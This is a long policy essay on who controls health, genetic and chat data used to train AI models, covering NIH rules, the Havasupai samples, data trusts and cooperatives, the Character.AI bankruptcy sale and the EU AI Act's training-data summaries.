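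After 23andMe went bankrupt, senators from both parties introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would require customers' express consent before a bankrupt company could sell their genetic data. The Genomic Data Protection Act would give people a national right to delete their data and to be told when a testing company changes owners. Neither bill became law in 2025. The Don't Sell My DNA Act would strengthen customers' position in a bankruptcy auction, but might not stop a buyer from using the kind of reorganisation plan Judge Walsh described.

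### Models trained on NIH data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, has written one of the few rules that deal directly with model weights. It keeps genomic data in controlled-access databases, and researchers must sign an agreement to use them. In 2025 it told those researchers not to share generative AI models trained on the data, or the models' parameters, with anyone outside the approved project (*Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*). WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence*, the university's summary for its staff, adds that researchers need NIH approval to train such a model, may not keep it after the project closes, and may not paste the data into a public chatbot.

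NIH justified the ban by warning that models "may memorize and leak underlying data". In a later notice, it described the ban as a temporary pause while it asked researchers which safeguards might replace it (NIH). In December 2025, it proposed revisions to its genomic data policy and a draft policy for all controlled-access data (Federal Register, 2025). AMIA (2026), an association of health informatics specialists, responded in March by urging NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

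The main drawback of the ban, as AMIA has pointed out, is that nobody else can check whether a model worked if the team has to delete it when the project ends. Keeping the model in a secure environment where other approved researchers could test it, as Foresight's team agreed to do, would solve this without releasing the weights.

The NIH rule names only generative models. That is too narrow, because the attacks that exposed individual patients in the tests described earlier also worked on models that classify X-rays or skin images. The rule works through an agreement, so it binds the researchers who sign and their universities. NIH can end their access to data, but it would have little power over a stranger who obtained a leaked model.

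### Purpose limitation for models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want a statute to cover reuse by third parties. Their paper *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024) begins with the example of patients who let researchers use their data. Once the data are anonymous, or have become part of a model, European privacy law may no longer apply, and anyone who has the model can use it to score insurance customers or screen job applicants. In *AI models*, an interview with the German technology news site heise online, they discuss a company that offers to recognise depressed applicants by their voices. Psychiatric patients might gladly help to train such a model for doctors and be appalled to learn that employers were using it.

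*KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* proposes extending purpose limitation to the model itself. A developer would have to declare a model's purposes in advance, and those purposes would have to be compatible with the ones for which the training data were collected. The limit would apply for as long as the model existed, including after it was transferred to someone else. Mühlhoff suggests that regulators could build on the EU AI Act's public database of high-risk systems. The Act itself does not treat the reuse of a model as a risk.

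A rule that bound later users of a model to the purpose for which it was trained would fill the gap left by the European Health Data Space. If an access body decided that the Dutch start-up's kidney model was anonymous and released it, an insurer that later bought the model would still be bound by the start-up's original purpose.

The permitted purpose is hard to define. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that organisations rarely collect data to train models. A strict test of purpose would therefore rule out training on most existing records, even for good uses. A loose test would achieve little, since a purpose such as "predicting disease" would also cover what insurers want to do. The declared purpose would have to specify who may act on a prediction and why, for example "to help doctors decide on treatment".

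Enforcement would be even harder. Someone can email a model as small as Delphi-2M, and the recipient can use it privately. A company could also record the model's answers about millions of invented patients, train a second model on those answers, and truthfully say that it had never handled a medical record.

The best objection to the proposal is that the law should regulate how models are used rather than how their training data was obtained. An employer that uses a model to reject depressed applicants harms them just as much if it trained the model on recordings it bought legally. A law against using such models in hiring would protect every applicant, wherever the model came from. The AI Act already classes AI for recruitment and for pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, which means the systems must be tested and supervised but does not ban them.

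If legislators had to choose between banning harmful uses and imposing purpose limitation, they should ban harmful uses first. But purpose limitation also protects patients who supplied the data and may object to helping an insurer, even one that breaks no other law. It would work best while a custodian still holds the model weights and can refuse requests, and worst after a public release, when regulators would have to find every user.

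### Which laws would have blocked which uses

The table treats each law as if it had applied where the case arose.

| Law or rule | Police and immigration use | Commercial use | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation | No, if another law requires disclosure | Yes for advertising, usually not for research with safeguards | Only while the data or model count as personal |
| European Health Data Space (permits from 2029) | No, existing police powers remain | Yes for insurance pricing, hiring and advertising, but not for developing health products | Not for training, and unclear once a model leaves |
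| UK 2025 Act | No | Not if the work is scientific | No, but Foresight's COVID-19 limit would still have applied |
| HIPAA | Rarely | Only for identifiable records | Only for identifiable records |
| Certificate of Confidentiality | Yes for research data, but not for newborn screening or Medicaid files | Not for further research that follows ethics rules | Not for further research that follows ethics rules |
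| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | No | Only for health insurers and employers | Only if the model uses the person's own genetic information |
| State genetic privacy laws | In a few states, without a judge's approval | Sharing without consent, but not the 23andMe sale as structured | Research without consent, unless the data are de-identified |
| NIH rule on generative AI | No | Yes for sharing models trained on its controlled genomic data | Yes for training without approval and for release |
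| Purpose limitation for models (proposed) | Only if it bound the state | Yes for uses outside the declared purpose | Yes, if regulators could find the users |

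## Trusts, cooperatives and community control

Privacy law and consent mostly protect people one at a time. Suppose researchers ask the 1,000 adults of a small, named community to join a genetic study of alcoholism. If only 100 agree, the researchers may still have enough blood samples to report that the community carries a genetic risk. An employer who reads about the study will not check who took part, so the finding can also harm the 900 who refused.

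Removing people's names does not prevent harm that comes from naming their group. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, which draws on a worldwide collection of DNA samples, warns that a group can be stigmatised when samples keep its label. US rules for research on people generally do not cover de-identified samples, so no ethics committee has to consider this risk. A custodian could remove the label too, but then nobody could use the samples to study the group's particular health problems, and a geneticist could often work out the ancestry from the DNA anyway.

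### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2008) describes what followed. The court took the disputed facts in the plaintiffs' favour, as the law required at that stage of the case.

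Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it, which she won. Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. Markow reported in late 1991 that the tribe's genes varied too little to explain its diabetes.

Researchers in Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples, producing at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon, and The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explains that their claim to be its guardians rests on this belief. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the research in March 2003 at a student's dissertation defence. Two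 months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation.

About 400 donors had signed a broad consent form to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. That wording could cover schizophrenia, and *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's ethics committee had approved research on it. Markow maintained that donors had agreed to wider research. But the donors thought they were helping with diabetes, and even a generous reading of the form would not cover migration, which is not a disorder.

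The tribe demanded $50 million. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe had brought on its members' behalf but let it pursue claims of its own, and 52 members sued separately. A state judge then rejected both cases because the notices the plaintiffs had sent before suing were defective. The appeals court revived both cases in 2008.

In April 2010 the university's governing board settled with 41 plaintiffs for $700,000, or about $17,000 each. The tribe got the remaining samples back. The journalist David Usborne reported that the university also agreed to help raise money for scholarships, a high school and a clinic. No court decided whether the research had been wrongful. In 2003 the members' lawyers had written that many of their clients had become afraid to seek medical care or give blood for a diagnosis, a serious problem in a community with so much diabetes.

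### A dispute over African DNA

In 2019 a former employee accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British genetics centre, of trying to turn DNA from African partners into a commercial research tool. Stellenbosch University in South Africa had supplied some of the samples, which came from Indigenous groups in several countries. Donors had reportedly been told that researchers would use their samples to study "population history and human evolution". In March that year, the university told Sanger to stop any commercial work and return the DNA and data. Seven months later it had received neither, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019).

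The Sanger Institute denied the allegations. It said a barrister's 2018 review had found no wrongdoing, and that intellectual property lawyers had later concluded it was not in breach of contract. One employee had proposed a commercial product, but the institute had not pursued the idea and had earned nothing from the research. Sanger arranged these reviews itself, though no court or regulator has contradicted them.

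The donors had little part in the argument, and neither institution had to let them decide. Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study* reported that Stellenbosch said it had contacted the communities "early on" to explain what it was doing and ask for their support in principle.

Researchers can avoid this kind of dispute by checking consent before they design a product. H3Africa, a network for genetic research in Africa, selected 350 samples for its own gene-reading chip partly by checking that the donors' consent did not rule out for-profit use. This complies with the consent forms, but a donor whose form did not mention profit may never have considered that possibility.

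### Four ways to share control

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom they owe duties to | Insolvency or change of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | Trustees, with advice from donors | A public purpose, such as medical research | The trustees' own creditors cannot take the samples, and a court can move them to a similar charity |
| Data trust | A trustee | The people who joined | A new trustee takes over, or people move to another trust |
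| Cooperative | Members by vote, and often each person for their own data | The members | Creditors have a claim on its assets, but no outsider can buy control without the members |
| Indigenous governance | The community or a body it chooses | The community, including later generations | Depends on the agreement with whoever stores the samples |

David and Richard Winickoff proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2003 that biobanks be run as charitable trusts. Donors would transfer their interest in a sample to a trustee, who would have to use it for the public's benefit, and the donors' representatives would advise on its use. A trust protects the collection from being sold to the highest bidder. But usually only a public official, such as a state attorney general, can enforce a charitable trust, so a donor who objected to a project might have no right to sue.

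Michigan borrowed part of the idea for its BioTrust for Health, which manages research on the state's millions of stored newborn blood samples and has a community advisory board. But the state health department runs the BioTrust, so there is no independent trustee to resist the state. The BioTrust, the programme in the *Kanuszewski* case, approved every request.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes data trusts, in which people would pool their rights over data and give them to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. It cites a 2019 proposal by Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence for many competing trusts with different terms, so that people could leave one they disliked. The beneficiaries of a trust can enforce the trustee's duty, which partly answers Judge Walsh's objection to imposing such a duty on 23andMe's buyer. Lawyers still disagree about whether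 a trust can hold data or only rights over them.

Health data trusts have mostly remained pilots. One British project asked people who had opted out of the 2021 GP data plan whether they would share their records through a trust, but it was a study and held no records. INSIGHT, which gives researchers access to eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and hospitals in Birmingham, is closer to a working trust. Its Data Trust Advisory Board, which includes patients and members of the public, reviews applications, though the hospitals remain the custodians of the data. In 2023 researchers released RETFound, an AI model trained on 1.6 million eye images, most of them from Moorfields. Anyone can download its weights for non-commercial use, and an advisory board cannot recall them once they have been downloaded.

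MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data and decide study by study whether to share them. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, account holders can become members, who vote at a general assembly and elect the ethics board that reviews research requests. Thousands of people have recorded hay fever symptoms for research on MIDATA's platform, which also supports SERO, a suicide prevention app. *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* reports that only account holders have the keys to their encrypted data, so MIDATA's managers cannot read the records without permission. If MIDATA failed and was sold, the buyer should not be able to read them without permission either.

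Patients can also do research together without owning the organisation that holds their data. *Taking patient involvement seriously* describes how 348 people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, organised themselves through the company PatientsLikeMe and decided to take lithium. Their results rebutted a study of 28 patients that had suggested the drug slowed the disease. In 2019 UnitedHealth Group, owner of the largest American health insurer, bought PatientsLikeMe. The patients had no vote on the sale, whereas members of a cooperative would have had one.

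Indigenous data governance starts from a community's authority over data about it. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the authority to control principle, the Havasupai council could have refused the migration studies even if every donor had signed a form allowing them. The principles are not law, so they bind a researcher only through a contract, a funder's rules or the community's own legal powers.

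Australia's National Centre for Indigenous Genomics applies similar ideas to about 7,000 blood samples that researchers collected from Indigenous communities decades ago. A board with an Indigenous majority governs the centre, which asks communities whether to keep the samples, study them or return them. In 2019 it returned more than 200 samples to Galiwin'ku, on an island off northern Australia, for burial. Other communities agreed to research, and in 2023 scientists published the genomes of 159 people from four of them. About a quarter of the genetic variation they found was missing from international reference collections. Knowing about this variation could help doctors interpret Indigenous patients' tests.

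### What contributors get back

Benefits can be shared through access fees, equity, cheaper products or research results. Fees usually go to the custodian. MIDATA's registered purpose, copied in onlineinfo.ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, provides for payment to the cooperative when people let others reuse their data. MIDATA reinvests any profit in its services and compares contributing data to donating blood. Paying the cooperative instead of its members avoids tempting poorer members to sell their privacy, but it also gives people little financial reason to join.

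Equity is a riskier form of payment for data than cash. When the British company Sensyne Health floated on the stock market in 2018, three NHS trusts each received shares worth about £5 million, plus a right to royalties, in return for access to de-identified patient data. By 2022 Sensyne had nearly run out of money and its shares had lost almost all their value, so a cash fee would have been worth more to the trusts.

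Discounts also depend on a product reaching the market. In 1998 the drugmaker Roche promised Icelanders free access to any medicines that came from its research with deCODE, a company studying their genes. Seventeen scholars have warned that the European Health Data Space has no fair way of sharing benefits, according to the Living Library.

Sharing results is the cheapest benefit researchers can provide to the people they study. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that the Arizona researchers never told the Havasupai what the diabetes study had found. The finding that genes did not explain the epidemic would have given the tribe a reason to focus on diet and other causes.

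The clearest example of cash reaching communities is a levy on rooibos tea. Under a 2019 agreement, South African companies that process rooibos pay 1.5% of the price farmers receive for it to the San and Khoi peoples, whose traditional knowledge the industry uses. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or roughly $700,000. The levy works because a few companies buy most of the crop and it is easy to weigh. There is no way to measure how much one community's genomes add to an AI model trained on data from millions of people, so a fixed fee paid in advance would be easier to enforce than a share of the revenue.

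### Few survivors and fewer refusals

The Swiss company register still listed MIDATA as active in June 2026, more than ten years after it began. Few similar bodies have lasted as long or grown large. The EU tried to encourage them with its Data Governance Act of 2022, which created a public register of data altruism organisations, non-profits that collect data people donate for the public good. According to datos.gob.es (2026), a Spanish government site, these organisations must obtain explicit consent that people can revoke.

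Only one data altruism organisation had registered by May 2025, when the European Commission dropped its planned rulebook for them, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). That organisation was DATALOG, a Barcelona association that handles data about cities, such as household energy use. The Commission reported in November 2025 that a separate register of data intermediaries, which may be businesses, had 27 entries, though officials had expected 100 to 150. People who answered a public consultation named legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to donating data, followed by low trust and a lack of lasting funding.

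The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would scrap the rulebook and the standard consent form and let governments fund these organisations. EDRi (2026) objects to the lighter rules, which it sees as part of a shift of power towards companies that hold data. Funding would probably help these organisations more than reduced paperwork would, because a non-profit that refuses to sell data has few other ways to earn money. But depending on government money will make it harder for them to refuse government requests.

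Indigenous communities have the best record of refusing requests for their data. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, despite repeated interest from scientists. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to sell recordings of Māori speech to an American company that wanted them for speech technology. Comparable refusals by trusts or cooperatives are hard to find. The cooperative MIDATA leaves each decision about sharing to the individual, so thousands of people could turn down a company without any public refusal.

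Te Hiku's refusal did not keep Māori speech out of AI. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, on internet audio that included more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori. A community can bind a developer who needs its data and signs a contract, but has little power over one who can get similar data elsewhere. The toolkit from Verhulst and colleagues contains sample contract clauses for communities, but leaves monitoring and enforcement to later research.

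Trusts and cooperatives find it even harder to bind governments. A court can order them to produce records just as it can order a hospital. MIDATA's encryption offers some protection, but not for copies that researchers already hold. Some federal appeals courts have held that American tribes are immune from subpoenas for their own records, though Congress can remove that immunity. In the EU, a cooperative large enough to fall under the European Health Data Space could have to supply data to permit holders even if its members had voted against doing so.

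Researchers object that shared control slows them down. Suppose a study needs approval from 20 communities whose committees each meet every three months, on unrelated dates. The average wait for one committee is six weeks, but the expected wait for the last of the 20 is nearly three months (3 × 20/21), even if none of them asks for changes. Talking to the communities takes far longer. The Australian centre was ten years old when the 159 genomes were published. Such delays harm patients, but without shared control there may be no data at all, as under the Navajo moratorium.

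These bodies may speak for people who never chose them. If a cooperative had 20,000 account holders, of whom 1,000 were members and 60 came to the assembly, 31 votes could set policy for everyone. Biobanks have a similar problem. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* notes that experts still lead many, if not most, access committees, even those with patient representatives. A tribal council has a mandate from elections, but members who live elsewhere or disagree with it may want to join a study that it has refused. Community approval should therefore be required in addition to individual consent, so that a council can refuse research on the group but cannot give researchers a member's samples without that person's consent.

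## Applying the lessons to the datasets behind general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained mostly on the writing of people who have never dealt with the developer and have no council or cooperative to represent them.

### What the models learn from

Most of the text used to train general-purpose AI comes from the web. Developers collect it with crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy each page they reach, or they start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens.

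Developers also pay for collections of data. OpenAI has licensed newspaper content from News Corp and discussions from Reddit, which earns money from posts its users wrote without pay. Some sellers are failing companies. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models.

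Developers learn from conversations with users what people want and where the model's answers fail. They also use synthetic data, which is text that a model has written for training. It made up about 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4 in 2024. Synthetic text still draws on the original contributors, because the model that wrote it learned from their text and may repeat details it memorised.

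Health information reaches the web through medical journals and patients' forums, and occasionally when someone loses control of a record. In 2022 Ars Technica reported that an artist known as Lapine had found photographs of her face in LAION-5B, an index of nearly 6 billion web images that developers used to train image generators. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 for her medical file. He died in 2018, and she did not know how the photographs got online. The index contained only links, so LAION could delete its entries but not the photographs.

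### Health questions and medical records

In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. It also announced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of the product where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps, and promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. Anthropic made a similar promise that month about health data people connect to Claude.

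A person who types the same symptoms into an ordinary chat is covered only by the standard terms. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. OpenAI lets people switch this off. Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats that autumn. It asked existing users to choose, with the switch already set to "on", and keeps the chats of those who allow training for up to five years.

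AI companies' contracts with businesses usually rule out training on the customer's data. A hospital doctor who asks a chatbot about a rash under such a contract may therefore have more protection than a patient who asks about it at home. If the patient connects medical records to an app that HIPAA doesn't cover, their privacy depends mainly on the company's promise.

### Character.AI's chats at auction

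Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Users told the characters about their mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). One "therapist" told testers that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). But the company acknowledged in its documentation that it trained its models on users' conversations.

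The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after at least seven families sued over suicides or mental harm. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed the company to transfer personal information in a sale, but Smalley reports that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The trustee wanted earlier versions put on record. In the 23andMe case, the judge applied the policy in force on the day of the filing. If Judge Brendan Shannon does the same, the July policy could apply to chats that people wrote years before.

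Character.AI's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions that states had set for its user data, Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). On 14 November the company chose a $10 million opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

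Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The states argued that their laws barred the company from selling personal information, particularly chats that people had written as minors or that contained sensitive details. They also asked the judge to exclude from the sale any models trained on such data, and cited the FTC's orders to delete models. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data.

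Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai set out the main terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, the apps, the AI models, and adults' accounts and chat histories, so that those users can carry on as before. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and the associated data. Disney separately won a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million.

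The states' pressure probably helped keep children's accounts out of the sale. But the states had asked for protection for chats written by minors, and some of those are in adult accounts. Someone who described self-harm at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, and so does a child who lied about their age. The sale also includes the models. If the company trained them on children's chats, as Kentucky alleges, the buyer will still benefit from those chats.

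Shannon was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. He could still impose conditions, and he has a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise him. So far, the states' objections have protected users more than a chatbot's assurance of secrecy has.

### How these datasets differ from a biobank

| | UK Biobank | Web text | Consumer chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to contributors | Volunteers who signed a form about health research | Usually none | Customers who accepted terms |
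| Record of origin | A code for each participant in each project | Often a web address, seldom the author's permission | Usually an account |
| Ability to withdraw | Yes, except from finished work and lost copies | Site owners can block later crawls | Users can delete chats or refuse training, but trained models stay the same |
| Control of copies | Poor until UK Biobank stops downloads | Almost none | With the company, until it sells or loses them |
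| Independent oversight | An ethics committee approves the biobank, which reviews most projects itself | Usually none before training | Usually none before training |

Consumer chats are the training data most like a biobank. People give private information to one identifiable company, which makes promises about it and can later ask them for permission.

The analogy with health data fails for most of the web. A man who reviewed a restaurant online in 2009 published his review rather than giving it to a custodian for a stated purpose. Nobody promised him anything about its later use, so there is no original purpose to hold a developer to. Professional writers may have a serious complaint, but it is usually about payment and competition, which are matters for copyright law. Asking every author for permission would also be impossible, because many are anonymous or dead.

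This does not excuse a developer who trains on Lapine's photographs or a patient's forum posts. A doctor's promise of confidentiality should not lapse just because somebody else put the file online. Developers should treat private health information found on the web as a leak and try to remove it, even if they need no permission to train on a restaurant review.

### Records of origin and permission

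Consent codes work only if people know which permission came with which data. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project. On popular sites where developers download datasets, more than 70% of entries omitted the licence, and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. A team of lawyers and engineers had to trace the correct ones.

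The EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For crawled data, large developers have to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

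Compliance is poor. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. AIAL grades the summaries on how transparent they are and how useful they would be to someone trying to exercise their rights.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 (Pleias, France) | A | A+ |
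| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most said they used Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had taken. A patient who had posted on a forum for people with HIV could not learn from such a summary whether a model had been trained on those posts.

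These grades measure disclosure, so a developer could get an A for honestly describing data it should never have used. They also come from one research group. Still, it is easy to verify that domain names are missing, and the high grades show that a developer can fill in the form properly.

The top grades went mainly to small developers that build on open data and have little to hide. A large company that published its full list would help competitors copy its methods and give authors evidence for lawsuits. Those risks to the company are real, but they are a poor reason for the public to accept a vague summary. Companies can produce better records when money depends on it. Jones notes that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

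Using only data with clear permission costs more. In 2025, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of openly licensed or public-domain text for the Common Pile. The 7-billion-parameter models they trained on this text performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size. This shows that the approach works on a small scale, but not that it could produce a leading model.

### Opt-outs for crawlers

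Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may copy which pages. It began in 1994 as a courtesy between programmers, and a crawler can ignore it. European copyright law now gives some such refusals legal force. Companies may copy material they can lawfully access to analyse it, unless the rights holder has objected. For online material, the objection must be machine-readable. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to obey robots.txt.

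Many website owners have restricted the use of their text. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues examined the sites in C4, a widely used collection drawn from Common Crawl. They found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of its text and 28% of the text from its most important sources.

Evidence on whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in late 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in publishers' concern about crawling, but researchers at Duke University also found that year that crawlers followed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and that some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. A site can set rules for a specific crawler only if it knows the crawler's name, and AIAL found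 that companies including Mistral had left the names out of their summaries.

Even if every crawler obeyed opt-outs, patients would not have much control, because the forum's owner decides whether to block crawlers. Copies also make a post harder to keep out of training data. If a post appears on four sites, and each independently has a 30% chance of blocking a crawler, the chance that all four block it is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. A new opt-out also does not remove pages from old archives. The team behind Apertus applied sites' current refusals to pages that crawlers had collected earlier, and other developers could do the same.

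In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues measured the effect of opt-outs by training small models with and without data from the sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance fell in specialised areas such as biomedical research when the team excluded major publishers. Opt-outs therefore do noticeable damage in health, although the missing text is mostly journal articles, which publishers withhold to protect their income rather than patients' privacy. Licensing the journals would solve most of that problem for a company that can afford it.

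### Independent committees

Access committees already decide on some AI projects. NHS England's advisory group does so now, and European access bodies will from 2029. As far as is publicly known, the leading developers of general-purpose AI have no comparable body that can refuse them a dataset.

The ombudsman in the Character.AI case comes closest. According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), Oregon and other states had pressed for one. The court ordered the appointment. The ombudsman, Thomson, is independent and can examine the sale of AI assets as well as chats. But the US Trustee appointed her on 18 November, 13 days before the auction and years after the company began training on the chats, and she advises the judge on this sale only.

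Reviewing the web one site at a time would take a committee too long. The C4 dataset contains pages from about 15 million websites, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 2.5 million hours, well over 1,000 years of full-time work. But a committee could review a developer's plan to train on health chats, or an offer to buy an airline's personnel files, because a large developer might make only a few dozen such decisions a year. Review would cause some weeks of delay and the loss of some data, which seems acceptable when the people concerned cannot easily refuse for themselves.

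The members would need access to the real data and the power to say no. UK Biobank's committee could refuse applications but could not tell what happened to the files afterwards.

### Limits on what a model may do

Purpose limitation, which restricts a model to its declared purpose, suits a program built for one task, such as predicting kidney failure. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare, so in practice developers publish lists of banned uses.

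Such lists are hard to enforce once a model's weights have been released. Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early version. Meta called this unauthorised and could not take the weights back. Companies that keep the weights on their own computers can enforce their terms better, because they can see requests and close accounts. If an insurer used a model run this way to guess customers' illnesses, the AI company might have a record of it.

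Relying on that trace also reduces privacy, since a company can detect a banned use only by examining conversations. The more thoroughly it looks for misuse, the more often its software or staff will read somebody's questions about a pregnancy or a psychiatric drug. To prevent monitoring from becoming another reason to store people's private information, companies should keep the data it gathers out of training, delete it quickly and let outside auditors check that they have done so.

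### Keeping dangerous biology out of models

Some researchers want to restrict training data for an unrelated reason: it could help someone make a dangerous virus. In February 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed tiered controls in *Science*. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model how changes in a pathogen's genes affect traits such as how easily it spreads.

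The makers of Evo 2, the genomic model described earlier, tried a cruder version of this. They left viruses that infect animals and plants, including humans, out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on them. But in 2025 another team trained the published weights further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. Removing data therefore works better if outsiders cannot both download the model and find the missing sequences elsewhere.

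Results for language models are more encouraging. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. This did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities, and the models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material. They could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. The test is weak evidence about much larger models, which may be able to infer what the filter removed.

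The aim here is public safety, and any effect on contributors' rights is incidental. Filtering out virus data does not help a person whose medical notes a developer used without permission. It may also go against the wishes of a patient who gave a sample during an outbreak so that scientists everywhere could work on a vaccine. Public safety and contributors' rights also conflict over transparency. A contributor wants a full public list of a model's training data, but a biosecurity officer would not want to publish a guide to the most dangerous datasets.

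Developers of biological models object that restricting data slows medicine. A model that has never seen human viruses is less useful for predicting which mutations will escape a vaccine, or for designing an antibody. They also warn that restrictions make data less representative. Rich universities can most easily arrange secure computers and vetting, so laboratories in poorer countries may neither contribute their data nor use anyone else's, and models would then do worst on the diseases found there. Human DNA data could also become less representative if governments kept it within their borders for security reasons. The Indigenous Australian genomes described earlier show how much a narrow sample can leave out.

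These are strong arguments against leaving every human virus out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did. They are weaker against the tiers of access proposed in *Science*, which would leave most data open and let approved researchers work with the rest. A secure data environment could serve both safety and privacy, but a single committee might struggle to do both. If a village had consented to the open release of its virus samples, for example, the committee's biosecurity expert might still vote to restrict access to them, while the village's representative might vote to publish them.
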